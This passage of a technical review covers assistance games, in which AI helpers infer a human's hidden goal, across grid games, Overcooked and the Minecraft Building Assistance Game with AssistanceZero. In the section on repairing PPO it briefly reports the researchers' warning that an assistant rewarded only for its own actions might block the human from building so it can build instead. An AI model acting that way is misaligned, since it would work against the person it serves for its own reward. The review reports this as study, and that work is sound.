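| Principal alone | 4.0 | – | 1.2 | – |

When movement is free, a principal acting alone already collects most of what is available, so even a perfectly informed assistant adds only 0.9. The assistant that has to infer the goal adds two thirds of that. The movement penalty makes help much more valuable, and the assistant that infers the goal then achieves 86 percent of the possible improvement.

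The penalty also changes how the principal communicates. In some episodes it takes one step toward a target object, and the assistant then collects the rest. In others it doesn't move at all, and the assistant infers the target from that. Waiting was also a signal in Malik and colleagues' kitchen game, which was solved exactly, but here two networks learned to use it by trial and error.

*Training an Interactive Helper* (2019) shows this delegation developing in a similar game where objects appear over time. The principal first learned to collect good objects itself. The two agents then learned to communicate and collect good objects together, before the helper took over nearly all the work. The principal's actions per episode fell from 29.5 when it acted alone to 4.0 with the helper, while the reward rose from 5.99 to 9.29 out of an expected maximum of 10.

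The assistant stores its belief in memory, as the bandit robots did. Without memory, and with no penalty for moving, the assistant moved 80 percent of the time but never collected anything. It did somewhat better when the principal was penalized for moving, perhaps because a principal that stays in its starting cell gives a signal that the assistant can read without remembering earlier steps.

### Following and asking

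In their second experiment, Woodward and colleagues limited what the agents could see, to find out whether the assistant would look for information. Each agent saw only the cells next to it, and all the objects lay along the edge of the grid. The assistant learned to travel with the principal until it saw a move that revealed the target, usually after two or three steps in the published examples. It then collected objects by itself. The pair earned 4.7, of which the assistant contributed 1.9.

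The assistant asked questions only in the third experiment, which used a small L-shaped grid with a single object. Each move by the principal carried a penalty of 0.1, and in half the tasks the assistant could see for itself whether the object was worth collecting, so the principal would have wasted effort by always volunteering the answer. An assistant that didn't know the answer asked by moving into the principal's view. The principal answered by moving until it saw the object, then taking one more step toward it only if the assistant should collect it.

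The pair averaged 0.4, with 0.5 from the assistant and −0.1 from the principal. If the object is worth collecting half the time, 0.5 is the most the assistant could earn, so this exchange worked almost perfectly. However, there were only eight possible tasks, and the agents had trained on all of them.

The exchange also depended on timing. The assistant's approach was a question early in the episode but meant nothing later, and a person who saw it would have no way to know this. In one example, an assistant that already knew the object was bad wandered into the principal's view late in the episode, and the principal didn't respond. Woodward and colleagues suggest that starting the agents at random points in the episode might prevent such habits.

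### Ten people and two fruits

The fourth experiment replaced the symbols with images of lemons and plums, and each agent saw an image centred on itself. Ten people unfamiliar with the research then took the principal's place. Each played 20 games with one of the ten trained assistants and 20 games alone, in random order. They had the same limited overhead view as the agents.

| Players | Joint reward | Earned by person or principal | Earned by assistant |
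|---|---|---|---|
| Trained principal and assistant | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Person and assistant | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Trained principal alone | 3.9 | 3.9 | – |
| Person alone | 3.8 | 3.8 | – |

People scored significantly higher with the assistant than without it, though they gained only about half as much as the trained principal. Most of this shortfall came from the 12 percent of games in which the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. In the remaining games, people and assistants averaged 4.7, statistically the same as the trained pairs.

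The published averages imply that the games with the wrong fruit averaged about 0.5, or at most about 1.3 allowing for rounding. A person with a mistaken assistant therefore did far worse than a person alone. The average gain of 0.4 combines a moderate benefit in most games with a large loss in roughly one game in eight.

That error rate is high for such a simple inference. An assistant that guessed at random would choose the right fruit half the time, and in principle one clear move toward a fruit is enough to identify the goal. With ten possible goals, the principal would have to convey more than three times as much information, and many moves would be consistent with several goals. Ten steps also leave little time to notice and correct a mistake, so the trial doesn't test whether people could do so in a longer task. The experimenters also assigned each participant a fruit to pursue, so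 participants weren't pursuing something they wanted themselves.

The trial shows that a network trained without human data can learn a simple goal from how a person moves. This was new for this kind of joint training in 2019, since earlier studies of emergent communication had not tested their agents with people.

### Private conventions

Woodward and colleagues attribute the wrong guesses to *co-adaptation*. During training, each agent adjusts to its one partner, and the pair can settle on habits that work only between them.

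In the second experiment, for example, both agents started in the centre, where neither could see any objects, so no direction was better than another. The agents in each trained pair tended to make the same first move every time, but the direction differed between training runs. This is an efficient way to stay together, but if the four directions are equally common, a principal and an assistant from different runs will set off in the same direction only a quarter of the time. If they go in opposite directions, they immediately lose sight of each other.

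Joint training does not discourage such conventions, because they all earn the same reward with the training partner. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) addressed the problem by using the symmetries of a game. If nothing distinguishes left from right, an agent should look for a policy that still works when its partner has swapped the two. In the card game Hanabi, agents trained this way scored higher with independently trained partners, and early results with people were also better. However, the designer has to know the symmetries in advance.

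Some tasks have a natural way to break the tie. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), Bullard, Meier and colleagues trained agents to communicate by moving their joints. The agents could find signals that worked with new partners when some messages were more common than others and everyone knew how much energy each movement used. New partners could then each work out that the most common message should have the movement that uses the least energy. In the fruit task, lemons and plums are equally likely, so frequency can't break the tie.

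### A population of partners

As a remedy, Woodward and colleagues proposed training the assistant with many partners instead of one. Simply training a group of agents together in random pairs does not work well. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, explain that a shared reward encourages the whole group to adopt the same habits, so the group is little more diverse than a single pair.

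For their alternative, Fictitious Co-Play, the researchers trained 32 agents separately, each with a copy of itself, and saved every agent at the start, middle and end of training. They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to work with them. Because the frozen partners couldn't change, the new agent had to adapt to them.

The test was a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Adding unfinished partners to the finished ones in training raised the new agent's deliveries per game from 4.7 to 10.6 when it played with a model of human play, and from 1.0 to 8.6 when it played with a partner that acted at random. In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play achieved the highest average score, and participants preferred it to every alternative. People spent much of the game standing still, as untrained partners do but skilled ones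 rarely do.

A population can still leave out something that people do. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trained a generative model on the play of simulated partners and used it to produce new partners. In one kitchen, this raised the score with real people from 64 to 88. But when the original partners had never learned to use tomatoes, the generated partners didn't use them either, and the agent trained with them played poorly with people.

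Averages also hide complete failures with particular partners. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with scripted strangers and reported the lowest score with any of them. Agents trained by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play scored zero on this measure, both in Overcooked and in a game where two agents must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. PopGen has a language model describe different styles of play and write a program for each. Training with these programs as partners raised the lowest score to 1.41 in the meeting game and 31.2 in Overcooked. The Overcooked result had a standard deviation of 44.6 over five runs, so in some runs the agent probably still failed with at least one stranger.

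Varying the environment also helps. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) found that training on many different tasks with a single partner improved performance with unfamiliar partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. In its foraging game, two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two locations. Agents trained with a population of partners in one environment failed when the locations changed. Agents trained with one partner across many environments coped with new locations, but with an unfamiliar partner they scored about half as much as agents trained with both kinds of variety.

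Zhang and colleagues also had 73 people play Overcooked with six kinds of agent. The combined method scored highest, even though it had never trained on the two kitchens, unlike most of the other agents. Its memory loosely tracked how skilled the person was, but not what that person intended to do next.

### When only one player knows the goal

In most of these studies, both players know what earns reward. Strouse and colleagues note that their agents need a known, fixed reward and don't infer preferences in general. Success in Overcooked is therefore only indirect evidence about an assistant that has to discover the goal.

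It may not even be strong evidence about conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, recorded situations that arose when independently trained agents played together, then used them as starting points for ordinary self-play. No agent trained with a stranger, yet in the three kitchens where strangers had played badly together, the gap between the score with the usual partner and the score with a stranger fell from 118 to 71, from 61 to 8, and from 104 to 44. Much of the original failure came from unfamiliar situations, and training with a population of partners also exposes an agent to more of these.

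Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens in which one player can see the recipe and the other cannot, a situation close to that of Woodward's principal and assistant. The table gives the agent's average score with its usual kind of partner, then with independently trained agents. The population method is Fictitious Co-Play.

| How the uninformed player can learn the recipe | Self-play | Other-play | Population |
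|---|---|---|---|
| Partner can pay to display it | 154 / −55 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Feedback after each correct delivery | 145 / −81 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Only by watching the partner cook | 172 / 36 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |

Self-play agents invented signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, and kept delivering the wrong dish when paired with a stranger who didn't share those signals. Training with a population gave the best results with strangers in the first two kitchens, though still far below what a practised pair could achieve. In the third kitchen, it did worse than plain self-play. The researchers used a fairly small population and think a larger one might help.

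A population must also cover the goals that people might have. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) simulated a robot arm that scratches an itch whose location only the person knows. As in the fruit game, the simulated people learned alongside robots. The researchers trained an assistant with people whose itches were in three areas of the person's arm and tested it on a fourth.

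In the simplest version, an ordinary recurrent policy earned a normalized reward of 0.79 with familiar people but only 0.25 with new ones. A policy that also learned to predict the person's next movement dropped less, from 0.75 to 0.48. Prediction also lets the robot keep training on a new person's movements without observing any reward. But when the simulated people also differed in how active they were, even this policy scored only 0.34 with familiar people and 0.25 with new ones. He and colleagues did not test the method with real people, and they consider the difficulty of generating realistic simulated people its main limitation.

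The two players can also develop their conventions after they meet. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study repeated assistance games that allow this. Their algorithms guarantee that the average reward eventually approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best joint policies would achieve, and they prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. Progress toward even this share can be slow, since halving the bound on the remaining shortfall per round takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. The guarantee also requires the human to follow a prescribed learning algorithm.

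## The Minecraft Building Assistance Game and the AssistanceZero algorithm

A programmer can write a reward function for either of the fruit game's two goals in one line. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write one. The BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 set four such tasks in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up and place blocks in a three-dimensional world. Agents had to find a cave, make a beautiful waterfall and take a picture of it, pen up a pair of animals in a village, and build a house in the village's style. The competition's proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), describes these as tasks whose reward functions would be hard to hardcode. Rohin Shah, one of the organisers, said on TalkRL that he would have no idea how to program a waterfall detector that works from pixels alone. Teams received an English description of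 each task and recorded demonstrations instead of a reward function. Human judges watched videos of two agents at a time and chose the agent that had done the task better.

The leading entries in both competitions used imitation or hand-written code. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the 2021 winner combined scripted subtasks, a navigation policy copied from demonstrations, and an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. The runner-up imitated the demonstrations with IQ-Learn. The third-place team also trained a reward model, but left it out of the final entry because it didn't visibly improve the agent. The 2022 winner, GoUp, relied on scripts and object detectors. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* that it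 scored an average of 0.73, compared with 2.17 and 2.43 for two human experts. Two teams that learned rewards from people's preferences scored slightly below the organisers' imitation baseline. None of the methods in these two papers kept a probability distribution over goals.

In BASALT, an agent gained little by tracking its uncertainty about the reward. It worked alone on a task fixed in advance, so it could learn nothing more about what people wanted while doing the task. The organisers allowed up to ten hours of human feedback during training, but none of the top teams in 2021 used it.

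Agents that learn from video have since done much better on the two easier tasks. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a video model to predict what a competent player would see next, and trained a second model to find actions that produce it. Their agent learned without any record of which keys people had pressed. It found a cave in 82 percent of runs and made a waterfall in 36 percent, compared with 95 and 100 percent for people. No learned method in their comparison completed the animal pen or the house in any run, while GoUp's scripts built the house in 91 percent.

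### A house plan that only the human can see

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) also uses house building, but makes the unknown goal the main difficulty. In its Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), an assistant helps a human build a house from a plan that only the human can see. Placing a block takes one action instead of a series of mouse movements and key presses, and comparing the house with the plan gives an exact score.

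The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid of 1,100 cells. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. At every step, a player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, break a block within reach, or place a block of a chosen type in a cell within reach. There are more than 20,000 possible actions if every combination of cell and block type is counted separately, but only a small share are valid at any moment. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps. Each player sees what the other has built or broken, but they cannot talk, so the assistant cannot ask questions.

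The reward parameters θ are the plan, which gives a target block type for every cell. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. No computer could apply Bayes' rule to that many plans one by one. But real houses are much more regular than arbitrary grids. A wall usually continues in the same material, and a roof usually covers everything beneath it, so the assistant can infer a lot about the rest of the house from a few blocks.

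The plans came from CraftAssist, a dataset of houses that people built when asked to make any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled some of the larger houses down to fit the grid and kept a separate set for testing. The assistant therefore starts with information about what houses in this dataset look like, and the tests measure whether it can help with new houses of the same kind.

The researchers wanted a game in which different kinds of help need different amounts of information. An assistant needs only the outline to dig out a foundation, but it must know exactly what the human has in mind to add the final decorations. They also wanted training to be affordable for academic laboratories. Their simulator runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft and can connect to the real game when a person wants to play.

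### A reward for getting closer to the plan

MBAG measures progress by *edit distance*, d(s, θ), the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current state s into the plan θ. The reward for a step is the distance before the players act minus the distance afterwards:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

The formula printed in *AssistanceZero* swaps the two distances, which would penalize correct blocks. The accompanying text gives the intended signs, +1 for a correct action and −1 for an incorrect one.

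Suppose the plan is a row of three stone blocks in cells 1, 2 and 3, and cell 4 should stay empty. The assistant makes one mistake.

| Step | Human | Assistant | Distance left | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 3 | – |
| 1 | places stone in cell 1 | waits | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | places stone in cell 2 | places stone in cell 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | breaks the stone in cell 4 | places stone in cell 3 | 0 | +2 |

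The rewards add up to 3, the starting distance, as they would for any way of completing the row, because each mistake gives a reward of −1 and its correction gives +1. A corrected mistake affects the return only because later rewards are discounted. With the discount factor used in training, γ = 0.95, the return in the table is 1 + 0 + 0.9025 × 2 ≈ 2.81. It would have been 2.85 if the human had placed all three blocks and the assistant had built nothing, and 2.90 if the assistant had chosen cell 3 instead of cell 4 at step 2.

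In this example, a correct block gains as much as a wrong one loses, so the assistant should place a block if and only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The reward also has no term for the human's effort. An assistant that reduces her work earns more reward only because the house gets built sooner. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measured effort separately, by counting her place and break actions.

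### Why PPO learned to do nothing

With a fixed human policy, finding the best assistant amounts to solving a POMDP. The researchers first tried recurrent PPO, the method used to train the bandit robots, with a network trained to imitate people acting as the human. The resulting assistant contributed an average of 0.0 percent of the house, and the human model took 203 place and break actions with the assistant, compared with 200 alone.

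Construction itself was not the problem. Another PPO agent, which could see the plan, completed 99 percent of a house within ten minutes.

Laidlaw and colleagues blame the reward signal. Both players' actions count toward one shared reward, so the assistant's return also varies with what the human does. The rewards for the assistant's own actions are noisy too. Suppose a certain cell should contain stone with probability 0.6 and otherwise stay empty. Placing stone there is worth +0.2 on average, but each attempt earns either +1 or −1. Even if the human stood still, it would take about 100 attempts for the average to be two standard errors above zero. The length of the task adds to the noise, because PPO evaluates an action using all the discounted rewards that follow it.

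Early in training, the assistant places blocks almost at random. These are usually wrong, so building tends to earn negative rewards, and PPO makes all building less likely. Once the assistant has nearly stopped building, it rarely learns which blocks would have been right, and training settles on a policy that builds little or nothing.

The PPO assistant in MBAG trained for about 4.9 million steps, while the bandit robots trained for 25 million rounds on a far easier problem. PPO might still learn MBAG with much more experience, but a method that worked in the small game did not carry over to the large one with a similar or smaller amount of training.

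### Attempts to repair PPO

Laidlaw and colleagues then tried to make PPO work. Removing the network's memory raised the share of the house that the assistant built to 2.2 percent. This is surprising, because the assistant has to infer the plan from what the human has done so far, and it suggests that PPO had not learned to use the memory.

They next rewarded the assistant only for its own place and break actions. In the three-block example, the assistant would lose 1 for its mistake, gain 1 for the last block, and get nothing for the human's work. This removes one source of noise, and the assistant's share rose to 3.5 percent. However, the researchers warn that an agent trained this way no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. It gets no credit for blocks the human places, so it may have an incentive to stop her from placing them in order to place them itself. Under the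 shared reward, a correct block is worth the same whoever places it.

The benefit of this change is also uncertain. In the paper's longer list of 21 PPO variants, the assistant without memory that was rewarded only for its own actions, with no other fixes, built 0.0 percent of the house.

The most successful fix added a loss for choosing the right material. Whenever the assistant placed a block in a cell that the plan also filled, this loss compared the block's type with the correct one, so the assistant could learn even from a block of the wrong type in the right place. The weight of the loss fell to zero over the first two million steps. Together with the two earlier changes, the loss raised the assistant's share to 7.2 percent and lowered the human's actions to 191.

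Other changes made little difference or did harm:

- Training the same network to predict the plan as a side task lowered the assistant's share from 7.2 to 2.8 percent.
- Removing the entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, lowered the share from 2.8 to −14.4 percent. The assistant's mistakes now outweighed its correct blocks.
- Removing the loss that trains PPO's estimate of future reward lowered the share from 2.8 percent to zero.

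No PPO assistant trained on the actual shared reward built more than 2.2 percent of the house. These assistants either stood or walked around, or kept placing and breaking the same block, which earns −1 for placing it and +1 for breaking it.

### Planning with AlphaZero

AssistanceZero is based on AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess and Go. AlphaZero chooses its moves with *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible futures from the current position. Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. AlphaZero then estimates the value of this new position and uses the estimate to update every move on the path to it. After many simulations, it favours the moves it has simulated most often.

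A neural network guides the search, with one output that suggests moves and another that estimates how well the game will go from a given position. The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests, so training adjusts the suggestions to match the search, and the value estimates to match the actual results. The better network then improves the next search, and the cycle repeats.

This works only if the program can work out what each move leads to. In chess, the rules determine the next position and the winner. In MBAG, the next state also depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a plan that the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore predicts both the human's actions and the reward.

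### Four predictions from one network

AssistanceZero's recurrent network receives the current grid, the players' positions, and a record of who last changed each cell. Let x stand for everything the assistant has observed so far. Most of the network is shared, and it ends in four separate sets of output layers, called *heads*:

- The **policy head** gives π(a | x), the probability of each assistant action a.
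- The **value head** gives V(x), an estimate of the discounted reward still to come.
- The **goal head** gives b(θ | x), the assistant's belief about the plan.
- The **human-action head** gives p(h | x), the probability of each action h that the human might take next.

The goal head makes a separate prediction for each cell, so it doesn't have to list 10⁴⁰⁰ plans. It outputs a probability for each of the ten block types in each of the 1,100 cells, or 11,000 numbers in total. These are enough to calculate the expected reward of a single action, because whether a block is correct depends only on the plan for its own cell.

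Separate predictions for each cell can't express how cells depend on each other. If a house is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, the goal head should give each material a probability of 0.5 in every cell. A plan drawn from those probabilities would mix the two materials. The search can partly compensate because it reruns the network after each simulated human action. Once the simulated human places stone, the predictions for all the other cells can shift toward stone.

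### How the search uses the predictions

Each simulation starts from the assistant's current history x and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose an assistant action a that looks good or that earlier simulations have rarely tried.
2. Draw a human action h from the human-action head.
3. Apply both actions to the grid. The simulator knows MBAG's rules, so this needs no prediction.
4. Estimate the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions.
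5. Add the actions and the new state to the history. If the tree already contains this history, return to step 1.
6. If the history is new, run the network on it to get the four predictions. Add the value estimate to the discounted rewards along the path, and use the total to update the average value of each assistant action on that path.

The choice in step 1 follows a formula from AlphaZero. The search picks the action with the highest score

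Q(x, a) + c · π(a | x) · √N(x) / (1 + N(x, a)).

Q is the average value of the action in earlier simulations, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. N(x) is the number of simulations that have chosen an action at x, N(x, a) is the number that chose a, and c is a constant, set to 1 for the assistant. Suppose N(x) = 16. One action has Q = 0.8, a policy probability of 0.5 and nine visits, so it scores 0.8 + 0.5 × 4/10 = 1.0. Another has Q = 0.6, a policy probability of 0.3 and one visit, so it scores 0.6 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 1.2. The search tries the second action next, although its average is lower, because one visit gives little information about its value.

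The assistant runs 100 simulations per step in training, far too few to try 20,000 actions. To narrow the choice, the search first selects a type of action, such as placing a block, and then selects the cell and material.

Step 4 estimates rewards differently for the two players. For the assistant's action, it uses the belief from before the human acts. If the goal head gives a cell a 0.6 probability of being stone and a 0.4 probability of being empty, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The search computes this with one subtraction, whereas PPO would need about 100 attempts to detect it.

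For the human's action, the reward estimate uses the belief from after she acts, because her action is evidence about the plan. Suppose the goal head gives stone a probability of 0.1 in some cell, and the simulated human places stone there. Under the old belief, her block would probably be a mistake, with an estimated reward of −0.8. But she can see the plan, so the block is probably correct, and a well-trained goal head will give stone a higher probability once the history includes her action. The assistant can't see the plan, so its action provides no evidence about it. The estimate for the assistant's action can therefore use the earlier belief without bias, and it varies less because it doesn't depend on which human action the search sampled.

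### The five parts of the loss

During training, the assistant plays in 256 simulated worlds at once, choosing its actions by search. After every 64 steps in each world, the algorithm stores the results and updates the network on a sample of recent play. It repeats this 500 times, for about 8.2 million steps in total.

The loss for one step is

L = λ₁ · KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ · (V − G)² − λ₃ · log b(θ) + λ₄ · KL(b ‖ b_old) − λ₅ · log p(h).

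KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. π_search is the distribution of actions the search recommended, G is the discounted reward that actually followed, θ is the true plan, and h is the action the human took. b_old is the prediction the goal head made when the assistant first played that step.

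| Part of the loss | Effect on the network | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π_search ‖ π) | The policy head matches the search's choices | 1 |
| (V − G)² | The value head predicts the reward to come | 0.01 |
| −log b(θ) | The goal head gives the true plan a high probability | 3 |
| KL(b ‖ b_old) | The goal head stays close to its earlier predictions | rises from 0 to 30 |
| −log p(h) | The human-action head predicts what the human does | 1 |

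The goal head needs the true plan only during training, when the simulator can supply it. After training, the network predicts the plan from the history alone. If stone belonged in a certain cell in 60 percent of all episodes with the same history, the loss is lowest when the goal head gives stone a probability of 0.6. For each cell, a perfectly trained goal head would therefore output the same probabilities as Bayes' rule, given the same human model and distribution of houses. It would learn to do this through ordinary supervised learning, without calculating how likely the human's actions are under each plan.

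This also avoids the problem with PPO, which could learn the value of placing a block only by placing it. The goal head receives the correct answer for all 1,100 cells at every step, whether or not the assistant builds anything, so an assistant that stands idle early in training can still learn from the human's building which blocks tend to belong where. When the predictions become good enough, the search finds blocks with positive expected reward, and the policy head learns to place them.

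Merely training PPO's network to predict the plan did not help. AssistanceZero also uses the predicted plan in its search to compare actions, and its policy head learns from that comparison.

### Overfitting to recent houses

The fourth part of the loss addresses the goal head's tendency to overfit to the most recent plans, which Laidlaw and colleagues observed in training. This can happen because an episode can last 1,500 steps and each round of play covers 64 of them, so the same 256 houses can stay in use for more than 20 rounds. The store of recent play holds only the last 16 rounds, so the network can lower its loss by memorizing those houses, which doesn't help it with the next ones.

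The goal head made the prediction b_old before training on that stretch of play. Keeping new predictions close to b_old limits how much the network can gain by memorizing. The weight starts at zero, when the old predictions are poor and the goal head should change quickly, then rises steadily to 30.

Without this term, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25.2 to 18.1 percent and the number of human actions rose from 154 to 167. Each share has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the two ranges overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

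Removing memory had a much larger effect. AssistanceZero's share fell to −0.6 percent, and the human took 192 actions. PPO had done slightly better without memory. AssistanceZero evidently needs more than the current grid to help, and unlike PPO, it learned to use information from earlier steps.

### How much of the house the assistant built

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant on 1,000 episodes with houses it had not seen in training. The human model was the same imitation network as in training. The PPO repairs in the table are cumulative.

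| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human model alone) | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| + reward for own actions only | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| + loss for block type | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search at test time | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

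AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house and saved the human 42 actions, about a fifth of the total. The share of the house completed rose by only 9 percentage points because the human built less, about 53 percent instead of 71. Roughly two thirds of the assistant's contribution therefore replaced the human's work, and one third was additional progress before time ran out.

The last row shows that AssistanceZero did just as well when it drew its actions directly from the policy head, without search. Its advantage over PPO therefore did not depend on extra computation when choosing actions. With the search on, AssistanceZero runs 20 simulations before each action in these tests, while PPO runs its network once. The search had already improved the policy head during training by giving it better actions to imitate.

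This result also helps explain PPO's failure. The memory version of PPO used the same basic network design as AssistanceZero, and a network of this kind can evidently turn a history of observations into helpful actions without search. PPO's network could therefore probably have represented a good policy, but PPO failed to find one. The comparison doesn't show that AssistanceZero trains more efficiently, because AssistanceZero trained for about two thirds more steps than the PPO assistant and ran 100 simulations at each step.

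Running a single simulation, which samples directly from the policy network, is also more practical on computers without a graphics processor, and the instructions for the released code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, suggest it for them. In that mode, the predicted plan has no direct effect on the assistant's actions. What the assistant has inferred about the house still affects them through the network's shared layers and memory, as it did in the bandit robots.

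### Signs that the assistant infers the plan

Videos of the assistant working with real people show examples of these inferences, though they use a version trained on a different human model. In one, a person outlines the foundation of a house, and the assistant digs out the inside. In another, a person starts a roof and then works elsewhere while the assistant continues it. In a third, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too high. When the person breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant helps break the others.

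The correction is the clearest case of learning during a task. Breaking one block directly reveals the plan for only one cell. To remove the rest, the assistant must treat that action as evidence about the height of the whole wall. The reward encourages this response without a programmed rule for corrections, since every wrong block removed earns +1.

### What the comparison leaves open

The table has no result for an assistant that can see the plan. Woodward and colleagues tested such an assistant in the fruit game, which let them show how much of the possible improvement their own assistant achieved. In MBAG, 27 percent is far more than PPO achieved, but it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from information that no assistant could have had and how much from imperfect inference or planning.

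The short time horizon may explain part of that gap. With γ = 0.95, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 1 percent of an immediate one, and episodes last up to 1,500 steps. The human model took 200 place and break actions in an episode, or roughly one every seven or eight steps, so waiting to see one more such action reduces the value of a later reward by about a third. An assistant trained this way has little reason to gather information that would help only much later in the build.

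The assistant's uncertainty about the reward in MBAG is also limited, because only the plan is unknown. The rule that turns a plan into a reward is fixed and correct, so the assistant isn't uncertain about whether the human cares about anything besides the finished house, such as doing some parts herself.

Finally, every assistant in the table was tested on new houses but with the same human model used in its training, so the tests did not cover new ways of building.

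## Simulated and real people in the Minecraft experiments

An assistant trained in simulation learns how people behave from the program that simulates them. AssistanceZero's goal head, for example, learns from a simulated builder which plans go with which actions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that stone belongs in a certain cell with probability 0.1. The simulated builder puts stone there with probability 0.2 if the plan calls for it and 0.001 if it doesn't, so once the block appears, the assistant should be 96 percent sure that it is correct. Real people make more mistakes. If they misplace a block there with probability 0.02, the chance that the block is correct is only 53 percent, but the assistant will still act as if it were 96 percent and may extend a wall from a misplaced block.

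The simulated builder's speed also matters. If it finishes most of a house in three minutes, the assistant can add little and gets almost no practice working with someone who needs twenty minutes.

### Evidence from Overcooked

Researchers had already run into this problem in the video game Overcooked. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the game to test how well agents trained without human data cooperate with people. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, then plate and deliver the soup for a shared reward of 20.

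Agents trained against copies of themselves had beaten human experts at games such as Go, but Carroll and colleagues explain why this success may not carry over to cooperative games. In a competitive game, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent can only gain from the opponent's mistakes. In their example, it expects a reward of 3 and gets 7. In a cooperative game, the agent may aim for a reward of 8 that depends on its partner choosing well, and get 1 when the partner chooses badly.

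For each of five kitchens, the researchers collected about 16 games between two people. They split the games into two sets and trained a network on each to predict a player's next action, a method called *behaviour cloning*. One clone became the training partner for a PPO agent, and the other stood in for a person in the tests. Agents trained only with each other scored very well together, but with the stand-in they struggled even to match a clone. The agent trained with a clone did much better with the stand-in.

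Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the other agents' habits. The researchers had excluded 41 games that were broken or in which the person mostly watched or obstructed the agent. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

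The agents failed when they expected the wrong behavior from their partner. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for the person to deliver its soup while the person filled the bottom one. But a model of a person can also be wrong. The clones played poorly in two of the kitchens, and the agents trained with them gained less there. A planning agent that expected one clone and met the other often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, partly because both players chose their actions without randomness.

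### Whether the partner has to be human-like

Carroll and colleagues mentioned another possible explanation for their result. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so it leads the agent into more varied situations, and this might help whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training one agent on many kitchens to test it. Later work has made the explanation much more plausible. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, self-play agents trained on many kitchens also cooperated successfully with people. The failures that Gessler and colleagues traced to unfamiliar situations also support the explanation.

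Results also differ on whether human data is worth collecting. Strouse and colleagues found that Fictitious Co-Play, which uses only simulated partners, did better with people than training with a clone of human players. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* compared the two approaches again with 80 people in two harder kitchens, and which one did better depended on the kitchen.

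| Training partners | Score with people, Counter Circuit | Score with people, Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26 | 34 |
| Population trained to be more varied | 76 | 64 |
| Clone of human players | 54 | 85 |
| Generated partners, adjusted with human data | 91 | 93 |

The results may conflict because the two studies put different amounts of effort into simulated partners and human data. Strouse and colleagues had 96 simulated partners and only five human games per kitchen, split between training and testing. The later study had 24 partners in its Fictitious Co-Play population and at least 15 human games per kitchen. Combining the two kinds of data gave the highest scores, although the lead over the clone was not significant in the second kitchen. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports that varied and deliberately imperfect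 partners help, based on a study with 40 people.

Training with partners who differ in skill and habits may not prepare an agent for people who want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. A Fictitious Co-Play agent still put onions in the tomato soup, which made it worthless. Its training partners had all pursued the game's own reward, so it had never trained with one that had a different preference.

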